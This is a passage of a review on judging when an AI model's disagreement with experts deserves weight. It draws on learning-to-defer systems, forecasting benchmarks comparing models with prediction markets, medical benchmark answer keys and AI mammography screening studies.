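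Jones and colleagues attribute such gaps to misleading shortcuts. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to need a diagnosis. A radiologist who knows about tubes would disagree with the model in exactly those cases.

If the model and the experts have independent evidence, the model should be right in a larger share of its disagreements with them when it is more confident. In the earlier examples, that share rose from 63% at 80% confidence to 89% at 95%. If the second curve shows the share falling as confidence rises, the model's confidence is coming from something the experts have learned to discount.

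### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats the cost of abstaining as fixed, but when a question goes to an expert, the cost depends on whether the expert gets it right. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a cost that can differ from case to case. If the expert has probability e of being right and charges a fee k, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error, the model should answer only when

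$$p > e-k$$

With no fee, this is the rule behind learning to defer, in which a system estimates both its own accuracy and the expert's on each case. A fixed threshold of 80% would wrongly defer when the model is 70% confident and the expert is right on only 60% of such cases, and wrongly answer when the model is 95% confident and the expert is right on 97%. Forecasting offers a similar reason to consider the reliability of the alternative. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) found in *TimeSeek* that models did best against the market when prices implied an uncertain outcome and worst when they implied a nearly certain one.

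*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the approach to 2018 work by Madras and co-authors. It also describes Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 training method, which adds "defer" to the model's possible answers. On each training case, the method raises the probability of the true answer and, if the expert got that case right, the probability of "defer" as well.

Such a system normally decides whether to defer before it has the expert's answer. It can learn which kinds of cases experts handle well, but not whether a particular expert disagrees with the model about a particular case. If the model is right 80% of the time on every kind of case and the expert 70%, the system never defers, and the user never finds out when the two disagree, even though the model is right in only 63% of those disagreements.

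### CoDoC and later systems

Two early medical examples appeared in 2022. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) reported a system that matched an existing method at diagnosing fluid around the lungs while deferring 36% of patients, compared with 69% for the existing method. Later that year, the preprint *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) described CoDoC, short for Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in 2023.

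CoDoC works even when users cannot modify the diagnostic AI. It needs only a set of past cases with the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion, and the result of a biopsy or laboratory test. From these it estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, smoothing the estimates because cancers are rare. It then defers to the clinicians at scores where they do better. The user chooses how to weigh missed cases against false alarms.

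Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two readers examine each case and a third may settle disagreements. In one configuration, CoDoC detected 68.3% of cancers, against 67.6% for the standard process, and correctly cleared 96.9% of women without cancer, against 96.1%. Human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. These were simulations using recorded opinions, so they don't show how clinicians would behave if they saw only the deferred cases.

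For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of five commercial systems that read chest X-rays, but not for the two best. Even tuning CoDoC's rule on the test answers barely helped those two, so no rule based only on their confidence scores could have done much better. The radiologists may still have had something to add, since CoDoC can't distinguish between two X-rays with the same score.

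Similar systems have followed in other areas of medicine. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes one for liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, and the model was better at recognising early scarring. Dividing the cases between them cut the number that needed a radiologist by 74% to 92%.

Much of the work published in 2026 drops the assumption of one expert with fixed abilities. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) sends each case to whichever expert suits it. On images with human labels, this method was more accurate than trusting the model when its confidence was above 50% and otherwise picking an expert at random. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) covers cases where a few experts are the best choice for most questions, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers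 language models whose experts are overloaded.

Experts also get tired. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their system tracks the expert's recent record and defers to the expert less when that record worsens. It beat standard learning-to-defer methods on three tasks, though the experts were simulated.

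In use, that system provides data on the expert's accuracy only for the cases it defers. When the model answers alone, the expert gives no answer, so any disagreement with the model's confident answers goes unrecorded. An evaluator can find these disagreements by having experts independently judge a random sample of the cases the model answered confidently. At the rate in the earlier example, finding 20 disagreements would take about 500 such cases.

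## Evidence from forecasts that contradict markets and professional forecasters

On short-term questions, the best AI systems now score about as well on average as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. For Cassi's system, a test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so the difference could easily be due to chance, though this doesn't prove the two are equal. The institute also warns that its human forecasts date from 2024.

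Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, makes this objection in *Not So Fast*. It points out that AI systems keep improving and answering new questions, while the superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, and mostly worked alone. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts, and randomised trials have found that teams do better than individuals. The institute has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

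The FutureEval tournaments, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, avoid the problem of an old baseline because professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the top ten bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The small gap also depends on selecting the top bots, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

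As averages, these scores don't show whether to believe a model when it contradicts an expert.

### Improving on a price the model can see

ForecastBench's organisers include a market price in the prompt for every question taken from a forecasting platform, so a forecaster can score well by copying that price. Dominus calls the score for submitting it unchanged the "copier line". Higher scores are better on ForecastBench's scale, and always answering 50% scores 50. The copier line was 70.9 in August 2026, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 4.7 points above the line, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 above.

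Dominus tested 527 entries individually. After the correction for multiple tests described earlier, none beat the market, and 442 scored significantly worse. Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they were given, but the test used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, so some of the 442 may have done as well as the older price. The entries also go back to 2024, so the count is a poor guide to the best current systems.

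A more direct test compares the same models with and without the market price. The organisers' own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price, little better than always answering 50%. They scored 68.1 with it, a large gain but still below the copier line, which is the score for submitting the price unchanged.

Some models' forecasts stay very close to the market prices they are given. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. To learn how accurate a model is when its forecasts differ from the market's, researchers have to hide the price from it.

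### When the market is unsure and when it is nearly certain

In their TimeSeek experiment, Lee and colleagues tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets covering politics, sports, macroeconomics, science and technology, and financial markets. Each model gave a probability for each market at five dates, from just after it opened to just before it closed, once with web search and once without.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best. With search, its Brier score over all five dates was 7% worse than the market's. It was 17% better just after the markets opened and 83% worse just before they closed. The last figure is high partly because prices are very accurate by then, so a modest error is large in comparison.

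Claude's forecast differed from the price by more than 20 percentage points in 303 of its 750 forecasts with search. Lee and colleagues sorted these disagreements by how certain the market was:

| Market price | Disagreements | Claude won | Claude's Brier score compared with the market's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 68 | 80.9% | 48% better |
| 30% to 40%, or 60% to 70% | 52 | 65.4% | 17% better |
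| 10% to 30%, or 70% to 90% | 102 | not reported | not reported |
| Below 10% or above 90% | 81 | 19.8% | 72% worse |

A win presumably means Claude's forecast was closer to the outcome than the price. For a yes-or-no event, this happens whenever the outcome falls on Claude's side of the price. Lee and colleagues give no results for the 102 disagreements in the third row, but Claude scored 19% worse than the market over all its forecasts in that price range. Since large disagreements contribute most to such a difference, Claude probably did worse than the market on those 102 too.

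If the prices near 50% had been right, Claude would have won at most 60% of those disagreements. It won about 81%, so its forecasts contained information that the market prices lacked. In the nearly certain markets, Claude would have won at most 10% of disagreements if the prices had been right, and it won almost 20%. Taken at face value, this means the market was overconfident there as well, even though Claude's forecasts were much further off.

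As a rough calculation, suppose every price in the last row was 5% and Claude always gave the same forecast. Its Brier score would then imply a forecast of about 60%, for events that happened 20% of the time. On those figures, the best policy would have been to move about a quarter of the way from the market's 5% to Claude's 60%. Adopting Claude's forecast would have put a user 40 points too high, and keeping the market price would have put them 15 points too low.

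These results are less certain than they look because the same market can appear up to five times. Claude's 16 wins in nearly certain markets could come from as few as four events, so the market's apparent overconfidence might be chance. The 68 disagreements near 50% could come from as few as 14 markets. If so, the 95% interval for Claude's 81% win rate would run from about 55% to 94%, which includes win rates that are consistent with correct market prices. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals and call their results descriptive. They also report these disagreements only for Claude, the best of the ten models. Three of the others scored worse than the market even when its price was near 50%.

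Information from after the forecast date may also have leaked into the searches. Lee and colleagues tried to prevent this by limiting results to pages from before each forecast date, but such filters can fail badly. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded search results for 60 questions while the outcomes were unknown, then repeated the searches afterwards with three search services' date filters. Depending on the service, the filtered results nearly stated the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions. With the worst filter, one model's Brier score improved from 0.224 to 0.080, far better than that of any forecaster in the study without leaked information.

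A leak of this kind would help a model most just after a market opens, when traders know little, and that is when Claude did best. Without search, Claude scored 2% worse than the market at that stage. But leaks can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2, also without search, scored 12.5% better than the market. Leaks also can't explain why Claude lost so often in nearly certain markets.

### Calibrated overall, but wrong to dissent

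In the main ForecastGym experiment, Tao and colleagues avoided leaks by saving search results every two days while questions were open. The models later read these saved results in order, with market prices removed. The 150 questions came from the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket and opened on 14 September 2026 with at most two weeks to run. Tao and colleagues excluded markets priced below 10% or above 90% at the start, the kind on which Claude had done worst in TimeSeek. By the time of their analysis, 144 questions had settled.

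Four of the models tested were GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, most of which were not their developers' strongest. On the last forecast before each event, their Brier scores ranged from 0.217 to 0.244, while the market scored 0.176 (lower is better). GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest model tested, was released after the questions had settled and only narrowed the gap, scoring 0.208. A group of stronger models might have done better.

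The average of the four models' forecasts was as well calibrated as the market and spread as widely between 0% and 100%. But when Tao and colleagues split the Brier score into its parts, the models' resolution was only about half the market's. The overall scores are consistent with this, since the market improved on the base rate by 0.050 and the models' average by 0.025. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored about 0.249 over all dates.

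Tao and colleagues also tried blending the models' average with the price:

| Weight on the models | Brier score, all dates | Brier score, last date |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (market alone) | 0.199 | 0.176 |
| 20% | 0.200 | 0.179 |
| 50% | 0.205 | 0.189 |
| 100% (models alone) | 0.224 | 0.219 |

The Brier score of a blend is a quadratic function of the weight given to the models' forecasts, so if a 20% weight scores worse than no weight, the best weight must be below 10%. Fitting a curve to the scores for all dates puts it at about 2%. On the last date, the best weight would have been negative, which means events tended to turn out slightly further from the models' forecasts than the price suggested.

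In the running example, where a model gives 80% and the market 30%, the ForecastGym results suggest a probability of about 30%. The models were as well calibrated as the market across all questions, but their calibration failed almost completely on questions where they disagreed with it. Such a failure was to be expected from the earlier examples with independent or shared evidence. The estimate is rough because it rests on 144 questions, and a stronger model might deserve more weight.

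A trading simulation gave a similar result. Tao and colleagues had each model bet a dollar whenever its forecast differed from the price by more than five points. When the models sold these bets two days later, they lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar, and the loss was significant for three of the four. Tao and colleagues attribute the losses to prices moving away from the dissenting model's forecast.

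However, trading costs probably explain much of the loss. On a contract priced at 50 cents, the simulated fees are 3.5 cents per dollar for each purchase or sale, or 7 cents for both, not counting the gap between buying and selling prices. When the models held their bets until the event was decided, they lost only 4 to 6 cents, little more than a single fee. A loss of about that size would be expected if market prices were right on average and the models' different forecasts added no information.

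### What the market knew

To find out why the models trailed the market price, Tao and colleagues looked at the dates on which the models' forecasts did much worse than the price. These were 19% of the total, and on the other dates the models beat the price on average. An AI judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, then looked for a fact that would have improved each of the poor forecasts and checked whether the models had seen it. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models had missed as to information they had misread.

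One question was whether an album would sell more than 50,000 units in its first week. Every search service returned projections of 46,000 or less, but the market price was 99%, and the album sold 61,000. Traders presumably had sales data that the web searches didn't find. Some models misread the evidence on another question, which was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All the models had read that traffic limits allowed at most 226, so the canal would have had to run at its maximum. Three still gave probabilities between 43% and 60%, while the market price was 6%.

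The judge's explanations call for some caution because it had access to the outcomes and was also one of the models being tested. A judge with access to the album's sales figure of 61,000 units can pick out the clue that pointed that way and ignore equally credible clues that pointed the other way. But a separate result supports the emphasis on missing information. Changing the search service altered Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of the four models.

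Models are sometimes better informed than the market. One question asked whether a new release would score above 90 on a review site. When reviews appeared, the models raised their forecasts sharply while the market price stayed below 50%, and the models were right. Their forecasts deserved more weight because they reflected the new reviews, as with the doctor and the new biopsy result.

### When dissent earned a third of the weight

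Alur and colleagues tested the AIA Forecaster, built by the investment firm Bridgewater, against the market on 322 events in politics, economics and technology, with forecasts at five dates for each. The market had the better Brier score, 0.111 against 0.126. But a regression to find the best blend of the two forecasts gave the system a weight of 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47, and the blend scored 0.106, better than either alone.

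If the system gave 80% and the market 30%, giving the system a weight of 0.33 would produce a combined probability of about 47%. In ForecastGym, by contrast, ignoring the models would hardly have worsened the forecasts.

The system's developers ran this test themselves, and the interval may be too narrow if it treats five forecasts about the same event as independent. The events had already happened, so search results could also have leaked the outcomes. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results revealed later information. On ForecastBench, replacing every suspicious forecast with 50% barely changed the system's score, though this doesn't rule out a larger effect on the harder set of 322 events. The developers also ran the system on markets that were still open. On the 64 that soon closed, it scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but that was too few events to show which was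 more accurate.

On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the system got a much larger weight of 0.87, and adding the market price didn't improve its score. But the system had already been given the price, and its Brier score on these questions was worse without it, at 0.085 instead of 0.075. A large weight on a model that had access to the experts' forecast is therefore a reason to trust how it used that forecast, but doesn't show that the experts can be left out.

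### Anchoring on company analysts

If experts know things a model doesn't, it seems sensible for the model to start from their forecast and adjust it. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, tested this on US companies' earnings. They gave 13 open models a company's quarterly report, some financial measures and the average of analysts' forecasts. Each model then forecast the company's earnings per share for the next quarter, stating a figure directly in one version and an adjustment to the analysts' average in the other.

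When the models started from the analysts' average, 60% of their forecasts fell within the range of the analysts' own forecasts, up from 41%, but the average error increased by 10.8. This may not be strong evidence against anchoring on experts, because the models saw the analysts' average in both versions of the experiment. The experiment therefore compares two ways of asking for an answer, not forecasts made with and without the experts' view.

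Second, the size of the increase is strange. Wang and colleagues give no unit, but if the increase is in dollars per share, the adjustments can't have caused it, because the models could move the analysts' average by at most 3 in either direction. The analysts' average would have to be much less accurate than the models' direct forecasts. Yet even the strongest models' direct forecasts beat the median analyst only about 40% to 43% of the time. A few companies with extreme earnings figures may therefore account for most of the average error.

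The models' win rate against the analysts is a better guide, since a few extreme cases can't distort it much. Anchoring raised their win rate against the median analyst by only 1.2 percentage points, which could be chance, and lowered it against the best analyst by 7.4 points. So anchoring made the forecasts more like the analysts' without making them clearly better, and it removed some of the models' best departures from the consensus.

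The models usually lost to the median analyst, even though they had read the quarterly report and the analysts had made their forecasts before it came out. The models may also have seen some of the actual earnings in training, since the reports date from 2001 to 2024. But these were small models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and much stronger ones now exist.

### Why the results differ

No study changed one feature at a time across all these settings, but comparisons within the studies suggest which differences matter most.

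An AI system's forecasting accuracy depends partly on the strength of its model and how the system uses it. When the market was near 50% in TimeSeek, Claude scored 30% better than the market price, while the weakest model, Qwen3-235B, scored 12% worse. The AIA Forecaster combines ten separate forecasts, has another AI agent investigate where they disagree, and then moves the result away from 50%. On ForecastBench, these steps together improved its Brier score from about 0.118 for a single forecast to 0.108. Averaging alone did not help in ForecastGym, where the average of the four models was no better than the best of them.

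Search probably matters at least as much. On the 64 markets that closed during Alur and colleagues' live test, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is much worse than always answering 50%. It could choose its own searches and follow up on what it found, whereas ForecastGym gave every model the same saved results. This makes the comparison between models fair but prevents a good model from looking for missing information. But search doesn't always help. In TimeSeek, GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market on political questions without search, and scored 48% worse than the market with it.

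The accuracy of a market's price also changes during the market's life. Just after a market opens, few people have traded and the price may not reflect all the public news, so a model that reads widely can find something the traders have missed. By the time the market is about to close, many more people have had a chance to correct the price. Lee and colleagues suggest this is why four of their ten models beat the market at the first date and none did at the last, though they didn't measure how much trading had occurred by each date.

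The market also seems to have an advantage beyond up-to-date news. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, had 15 models answer questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, using only their training, and compared each model with the market price on the date its training data ended. The models' Brier scores were 1.6 to 2.6 times the market's. The models couldn't search, so the result doesn't apply directly to systems like the AIA Forecaster, but it suggests that traders made better use of information from the same period.

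Finally, it matters whether the model has seen the market price. When Gemini could see the price in ForecastGym, it moved its forecast about halfway towards it. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but remained 0.010 worse than the market's. Gemini's original disagreements with the market deserved almost no weight, so it should have moved nearly all the way. How far to move depends on the model, and the AIA Forecaster's record would justify keeping about a third of its disagreement.

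Models that rely too heavily on the market price have the opposite problem. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test of an AI system's forecasts of US interest-rate decisions. The system matched the market, but its explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". In September 2025, superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100% when the market was in the low 90s, and the cut happened. This is only one event, and their Brier score beat the market's by less than 0.01, but a system that follows the price can't make even that small improvement.

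### From short-term events to long-running and contested claims

Nearly all of this evidence concerns events whose outcomes could be checked within a few months. ForecastGym's questions closed within two weeks. The spring 2026 round of FutureEval used 297 questions that, according to Metaculus, resolved between January and May. Many of the claims on which people most want to know whether to trust a model over experts can't be checked that soon, such as whether a new technology will be profitable in 20 years or whether a disputed economic theory is right.

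Even among short-term events, a model's success on one subject is a poor guide to its success on another. In TimeSeek, Claude's Brier score was 29% better than the market's on sports and 16% better on macroeconomics, but 38% worse on politics and 61% worse on financial markets. In ForecastGym, the models nearly matched the market on standard sports bets, and almost all of the gap came from other subjects, including cultural questions such as album sales. Each subject had few questions, so the exact figures are unreliable. But if a model's performance against market prices varies this much between sports and finance, a good overall record is weak evidence that the model is right when it disagrees with experts on a scientific controversy.

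Corrections for a general tendency, such as the AIA Forecaster's giving probabilities too close to 50%, may carry over better to other questions. A formula that Alur and colleagues fitted to ForecastBench questions improved the Brier score on ForecastBench from 0.1140 to 0.1071. One fitted to a different set of forecasting questions improved the ForecastBench score to 0.1104, about half as much. So some of what an evaluator learns about a model's calibration on one set of questions is useful on another. However, both sets were forecasting questions about events, and correcting excessive caution is easier than giving a model knowledge it lacks.

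The way researchers choose questions is another obstacle. Tao and colleagues used an AI reviewer to remove questions with vague rules or hard-to-verify outcomes. A forecast can't be scored without a clear outcome, but this filtering removes the claims that remain contested because people disagree about what would settle them. Good Judgment makes a related complaint about ForecastBench. Some of its market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered with little more than a database, while clients ask about new risks and political situations for which there is little data.

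A scientific consensus may also take years to change, and the person who first sees a mistake in it may gain little from pointing it out. Market prices, by contrast, change within minutes of important news, and traders can make money by correcting mistakes. This could make a consensus easier for a model to improve on than a mature market. But scientists often have the private data and unwritten know-how described earlier, which could make it harder. Results from comparing forecasts with market prices don't show which effect is larger.

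The closest parallel to a firm consensus is probably a market priced below 10% or above 90%. When Claude disagreed with such markets it was usually wrong, but it was right about twice as often as the prices implied. If the same pattern holds for expert opinion, a model that confidently rejects a firm consensus is probably wrong, but its disagreement might be a good reason to look at the question again. The analogy is loose, since many of those markets were near certainty only because the event was almost over.

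Many long-range claims imply earlier events, so an evaluator can learn something about them before the final outcome is known. If a model and a panel of engineers disagree about whether a new type of reactor will be profitable by 2045, they probably also disagree about when the first one will be finished, what it will cost and how often it will shut down. If both sides gave probabilities for these milestones in advance, the evaluator could compare the model with the experts who disagree with it, on the subject in dispute. The side that predicts the milestones better might still be wrong about the final outcome, because a model could be good at forecasting construction delays and bad at forecasting energy prices two decades later.

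## Evidence from medicine: expert labels and later outcomes

A forecasting question is settled by whether the event happens, but when a model and a doctor disagree about a scan or a treatment, an evaluator has to choose what will count as the truth. The evaluator can ask other doctors, or wait for a biopsy, a later scan or the patient's recovery. This later evidence takes longer to get but depends less on the opinions in dispute.

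### When experts write the answer key

Suppose a model gives 80% to each of 100 claims that a panel of doctors rejects, and 60 of the claims are true. If the panel's verdicts are the answer key, all 100 claims count as false. The model then appears overconfident by 80 percentage points instead of 20, and its Brier score on these claims is 0.64 instead of 0.28. It would get the same result even if all 100 claims were true, so this test can't measure the model's calibration on claims where it disagrees with the panel. A second panel helps only where its mistakes differ from the first panel's.

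Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, show how little agreement with experts can establish. They used data from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well language models answer health questions. In part of the data, GPT-4.1 and two clinicians each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors:

| | Both clinicians found no errors | Clinicians split | Both clinicians found errors |
|---|---|---|---|
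| GPT-4.1 found no errors | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| GPT-4.1 found errors | 221 | 208 | 205 |

All three agreed on 3,380 of the 5,105 items, or 66.2%. Kaul and Khurshid assume that these unanimous answers were right. GPT-4.1's accuracy could then be anywhere from 66.2%, if it was wrong on all the remaining items, to 100%, if it was right on all of them. The clinicians' accuracy would be about 88% in the first case and 78.5% in the second. HealthBench's developers had concluded that GPT-4.1 agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another, which can be true in either case.

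Evaluators usually assume that two clinicians who agree are right, even when the model contradicts them. GPT-4.1 contradicted both clinicians on 467 items. Marking it wrong on all of them caps its accuracy at 91%.

A rough calculation suggests that this assumption matters. The clinicians disagreed on 25% of the items. If they were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each was right about 86% of the time, and both were wrong on about 2% of items, or 106. Whenever GPT-4.1 was right on one of those 106 items, it contradicted both clinicians, so the item is among the 467. Mistakes in the answer key could therefore account for up to 23% of the model's apparent errors among the 467. The share could be higher if the clinicians tended to make the same mistakes.

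A model can also agree with clinicians in most cases and still miss many of the errors they find. GPT-4.1 found no errors in 55% of the answers in which both clinicians found some. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which only five of 100 medical notes are unsafe, so a model can miss all five and still agree with clinicians on 90 notes.

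### How much physicians disagree with one another

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, covering many criteria besides factual accuracy. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Their agreement was better than chance, but not by a wide margin, since they approved 77% of the answers overall and two physicians who approved that share at random would have disagreed on 35%.

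A few unusually harsh or lenient physicians don't explain the disagreement. Differences in leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation to the individual case, but that figure includes real differences in quality between answers as well as disagreement. Most cases had only two graders, which makes it hard to tell a considered difference of opinion from a careless mistake.

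Some disagreement seems avoidable. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguous, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. But these problems with the questions explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most disagreement would probably remain even with better questions.

Experts can look incompetent when they are graded against one other expert's judgment. In Sharma, Long and colleagues' *CheXthought* (2026), 501 radiologists and trainees interpreted chest X-rays, and the study measured their accuracy by agreement with one earlier radiologist's report. They scored 29% when they mentioned the patient's history or other context and 25% when they didn't. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the report may be wrong.

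Guidelines and official drug labels leave out much of what doctors know, which limits their use as a standard for grading answers. Kaul and Khurshid describe a 28-year-old woman whose repeated pancreatitis stopped after she took ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. They turned her case into a multiple-choice question. Two automated checks, modelled on those used to build a medical test, accepted "ineffective" as the correct answer because they relied on the drug's label, which doesn't cover unapproved uses. A model that answered "effective, with low certainty" would have been marked wrong.

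One patient's recovery is weak evidence that the drug worked. The test that used these checks also had pharmacists review its questions. But Kaul and Khurshid found that 702 of 789 studies that tested language models on treatment decisions used guidelines or human opinion as the answer key.

An answer key written by clinicians may still reflect guidelines. In a later version of HealthBench, Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86% of the clinicians' criteria on medical facts and decisions to guidelines or similar documents. In large studies, actual care followed guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. The two percentages measure different things, but they suggest that doctors may follow guidelines more closely when grading than when treating patients.

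### Breast scans on which software and radiologists disagree

Breast screening provides better evidence, because a biopsy can show whether a suspicious area is cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists normally read each scan. When they used the AI viewer, they first made their own judgement. If a radiologist called a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

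| Stage | Women | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Screened with the AI viewer | 260,739 | |
| Software considered the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Radiologist saw an alert | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Doctors recalled the woman for tests | 541 | 50% |
| Tests confirmed cancer | 204 | 38% |

At least 9% of the alerts radiologists saw concerned a woman with cancer, compared with 0.6% of all women in the group. The software had clearly detected signs of cancer that radiologists had missed. It was also wrong at least 337 times, but alerts can be worth following even if most are wrong. Only about 15% of the women the programme recalls turn out to have cancer.

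The second radiologist might have caught some of the 204 cancers without the alerts. After statistical adjustment, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the viewer and 5.7 without it. Radiologists chose when to use the viewer, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. It might never have harmed some of the women, so a biopsy can confirm that the software was right about the scan without showing that the patient benefited.

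Even a biopsy involves some expert judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75% of the time overall, and only 48% of the time for borderline abnormalities.

PRAIM also recorded the opposite disagreement, in which the software tagged a scan as normal but a radiologist found it suspicious. With the AI viewer, these cases led to 1,905 recalls, which found 20 cancers, a yield of about 1%. Recalls that followed an accepted alert had a yield of 38%. The normal tag was therefore usually right in these disagreements, but following it every time would have missed those 20 cancers.

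Some radiologists may have trusted the "normal" tag too much. Among scans that the software rated normal, radiologists who could see the tag found 1.3 cancers per 10,000, while those who couldn't see it found 2.3. The difference is barely larger than chance would explain, and the two groups of scans may have differed in other ways.

Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD trial makes it possible to compare flags from AI alone with flags from a radiologist alone. The AI and two radiologists each read scans from 54,991 women, and a consensus discussion then considered every scan that any of them had flagged. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (2025), report what happened next:

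| Who flagged the scan | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers | Cancers per recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 | 19 | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 | 9 | 3% |
| Both radiologists, but not AI | 629 | 360 | 9 | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 | 61 | 25% |
| All three | 484 | 400 | 137 | 34% |

Scans flagged only by AI led to a third as many recalls as scans flagged by one radiologist, but to twice as many cancer diagnoses. Cancer was found in 22% of the women recalled after an AI flag and 3% of those recalled after a radiologist's flag. This gap exaggerates the AI's advantage, because the consensus discussion had already dismissed 95% of the AI's flags and 86% of the radiologist's. Of all flags, 1.0% of the AI's and 0.5% of the radiologist's led to a cancer diagnosis, a difference that could be due to chance because there were only 28 cancers in the two groups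 combined. The doctors do seem to have demanded stronger evidence before recalling a woman because of an AI flag.

The absence of an AI flag was informative too. When both radiologists flagged a scan and the AI didn't, only 2.5% of recalls found cancer. Someone who knew only that two experts disagreed with the software would probably have expected a much higher figure.

These studies help a user decide which source to follow, but they don't test calibration in the sense used so far, because an alert is a yes-or-no signal without a probability. Testing calibration would require the software's probability for each disputed scan and the eventual outcome for every woman, including those who weren't recalled.

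### What happens to the alerts that doctors overrule

Doctors normally test only the women they recall. If they dismiss a correct alert from the software, it counts as a false alarm unless the cancer is found later. This is called partial verification, and it can make the software look worse than it is.

In PRAIM, 204 of the 2,233 alerts led to a confirmed cancer and 337 led to a recall that found no cancer. The other 1,692 have no reported test result, so the share of correct alerts could be anywhere from 9% to 85%. The true figure must be close to the bottom of that range, since screening finds cancer in fewer than 1% of women, but even a few undetected cancers can change the count of correct flags substantially. In ScreenTrustCAD, doctors dismissed 1,800 of the scans that only the AI had flagged. If 1% of those women had cancer, the AI's correct flags would nearly double, from 19 to 37.

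Researchers sometimes fill the gap by assuming that the doctors were right. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) counts a case as negative if doctors recommended no further tests. Every alert they overruled therefore counts as a false alarm, and the experts' judgments are again the standard for correctness. A system such as CoDoC would learn from such records to defer to radiologists too often.

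Even a careful second review leaves some outcomes unknown. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on Scotland's GEMINI study, in which readers re-examined the scans of 1,345 women whom the AI had flagged but the usual two-reader process had not recalled. Most of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. The readers recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. The outcomes for the other 1,290 women will be clearer after three years of follow-up.

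The remedy is to follow every woman, recalled or not, until after her next screening. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, did this with past scans from 45,602 women at two London centres, where women are screened every three years. They counted any cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including interval cancers, which cause symptoms between screenings, and cancers found at the next screening. Readers then settled disagreements between Google's AI and the original first reader as they would in practice.

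The readers overruled the AI's flags on 93 women who had cancer or were later diagnosed with it. Of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screening. A study that tested only recalled women would have counted these 80 flags as false alarms.

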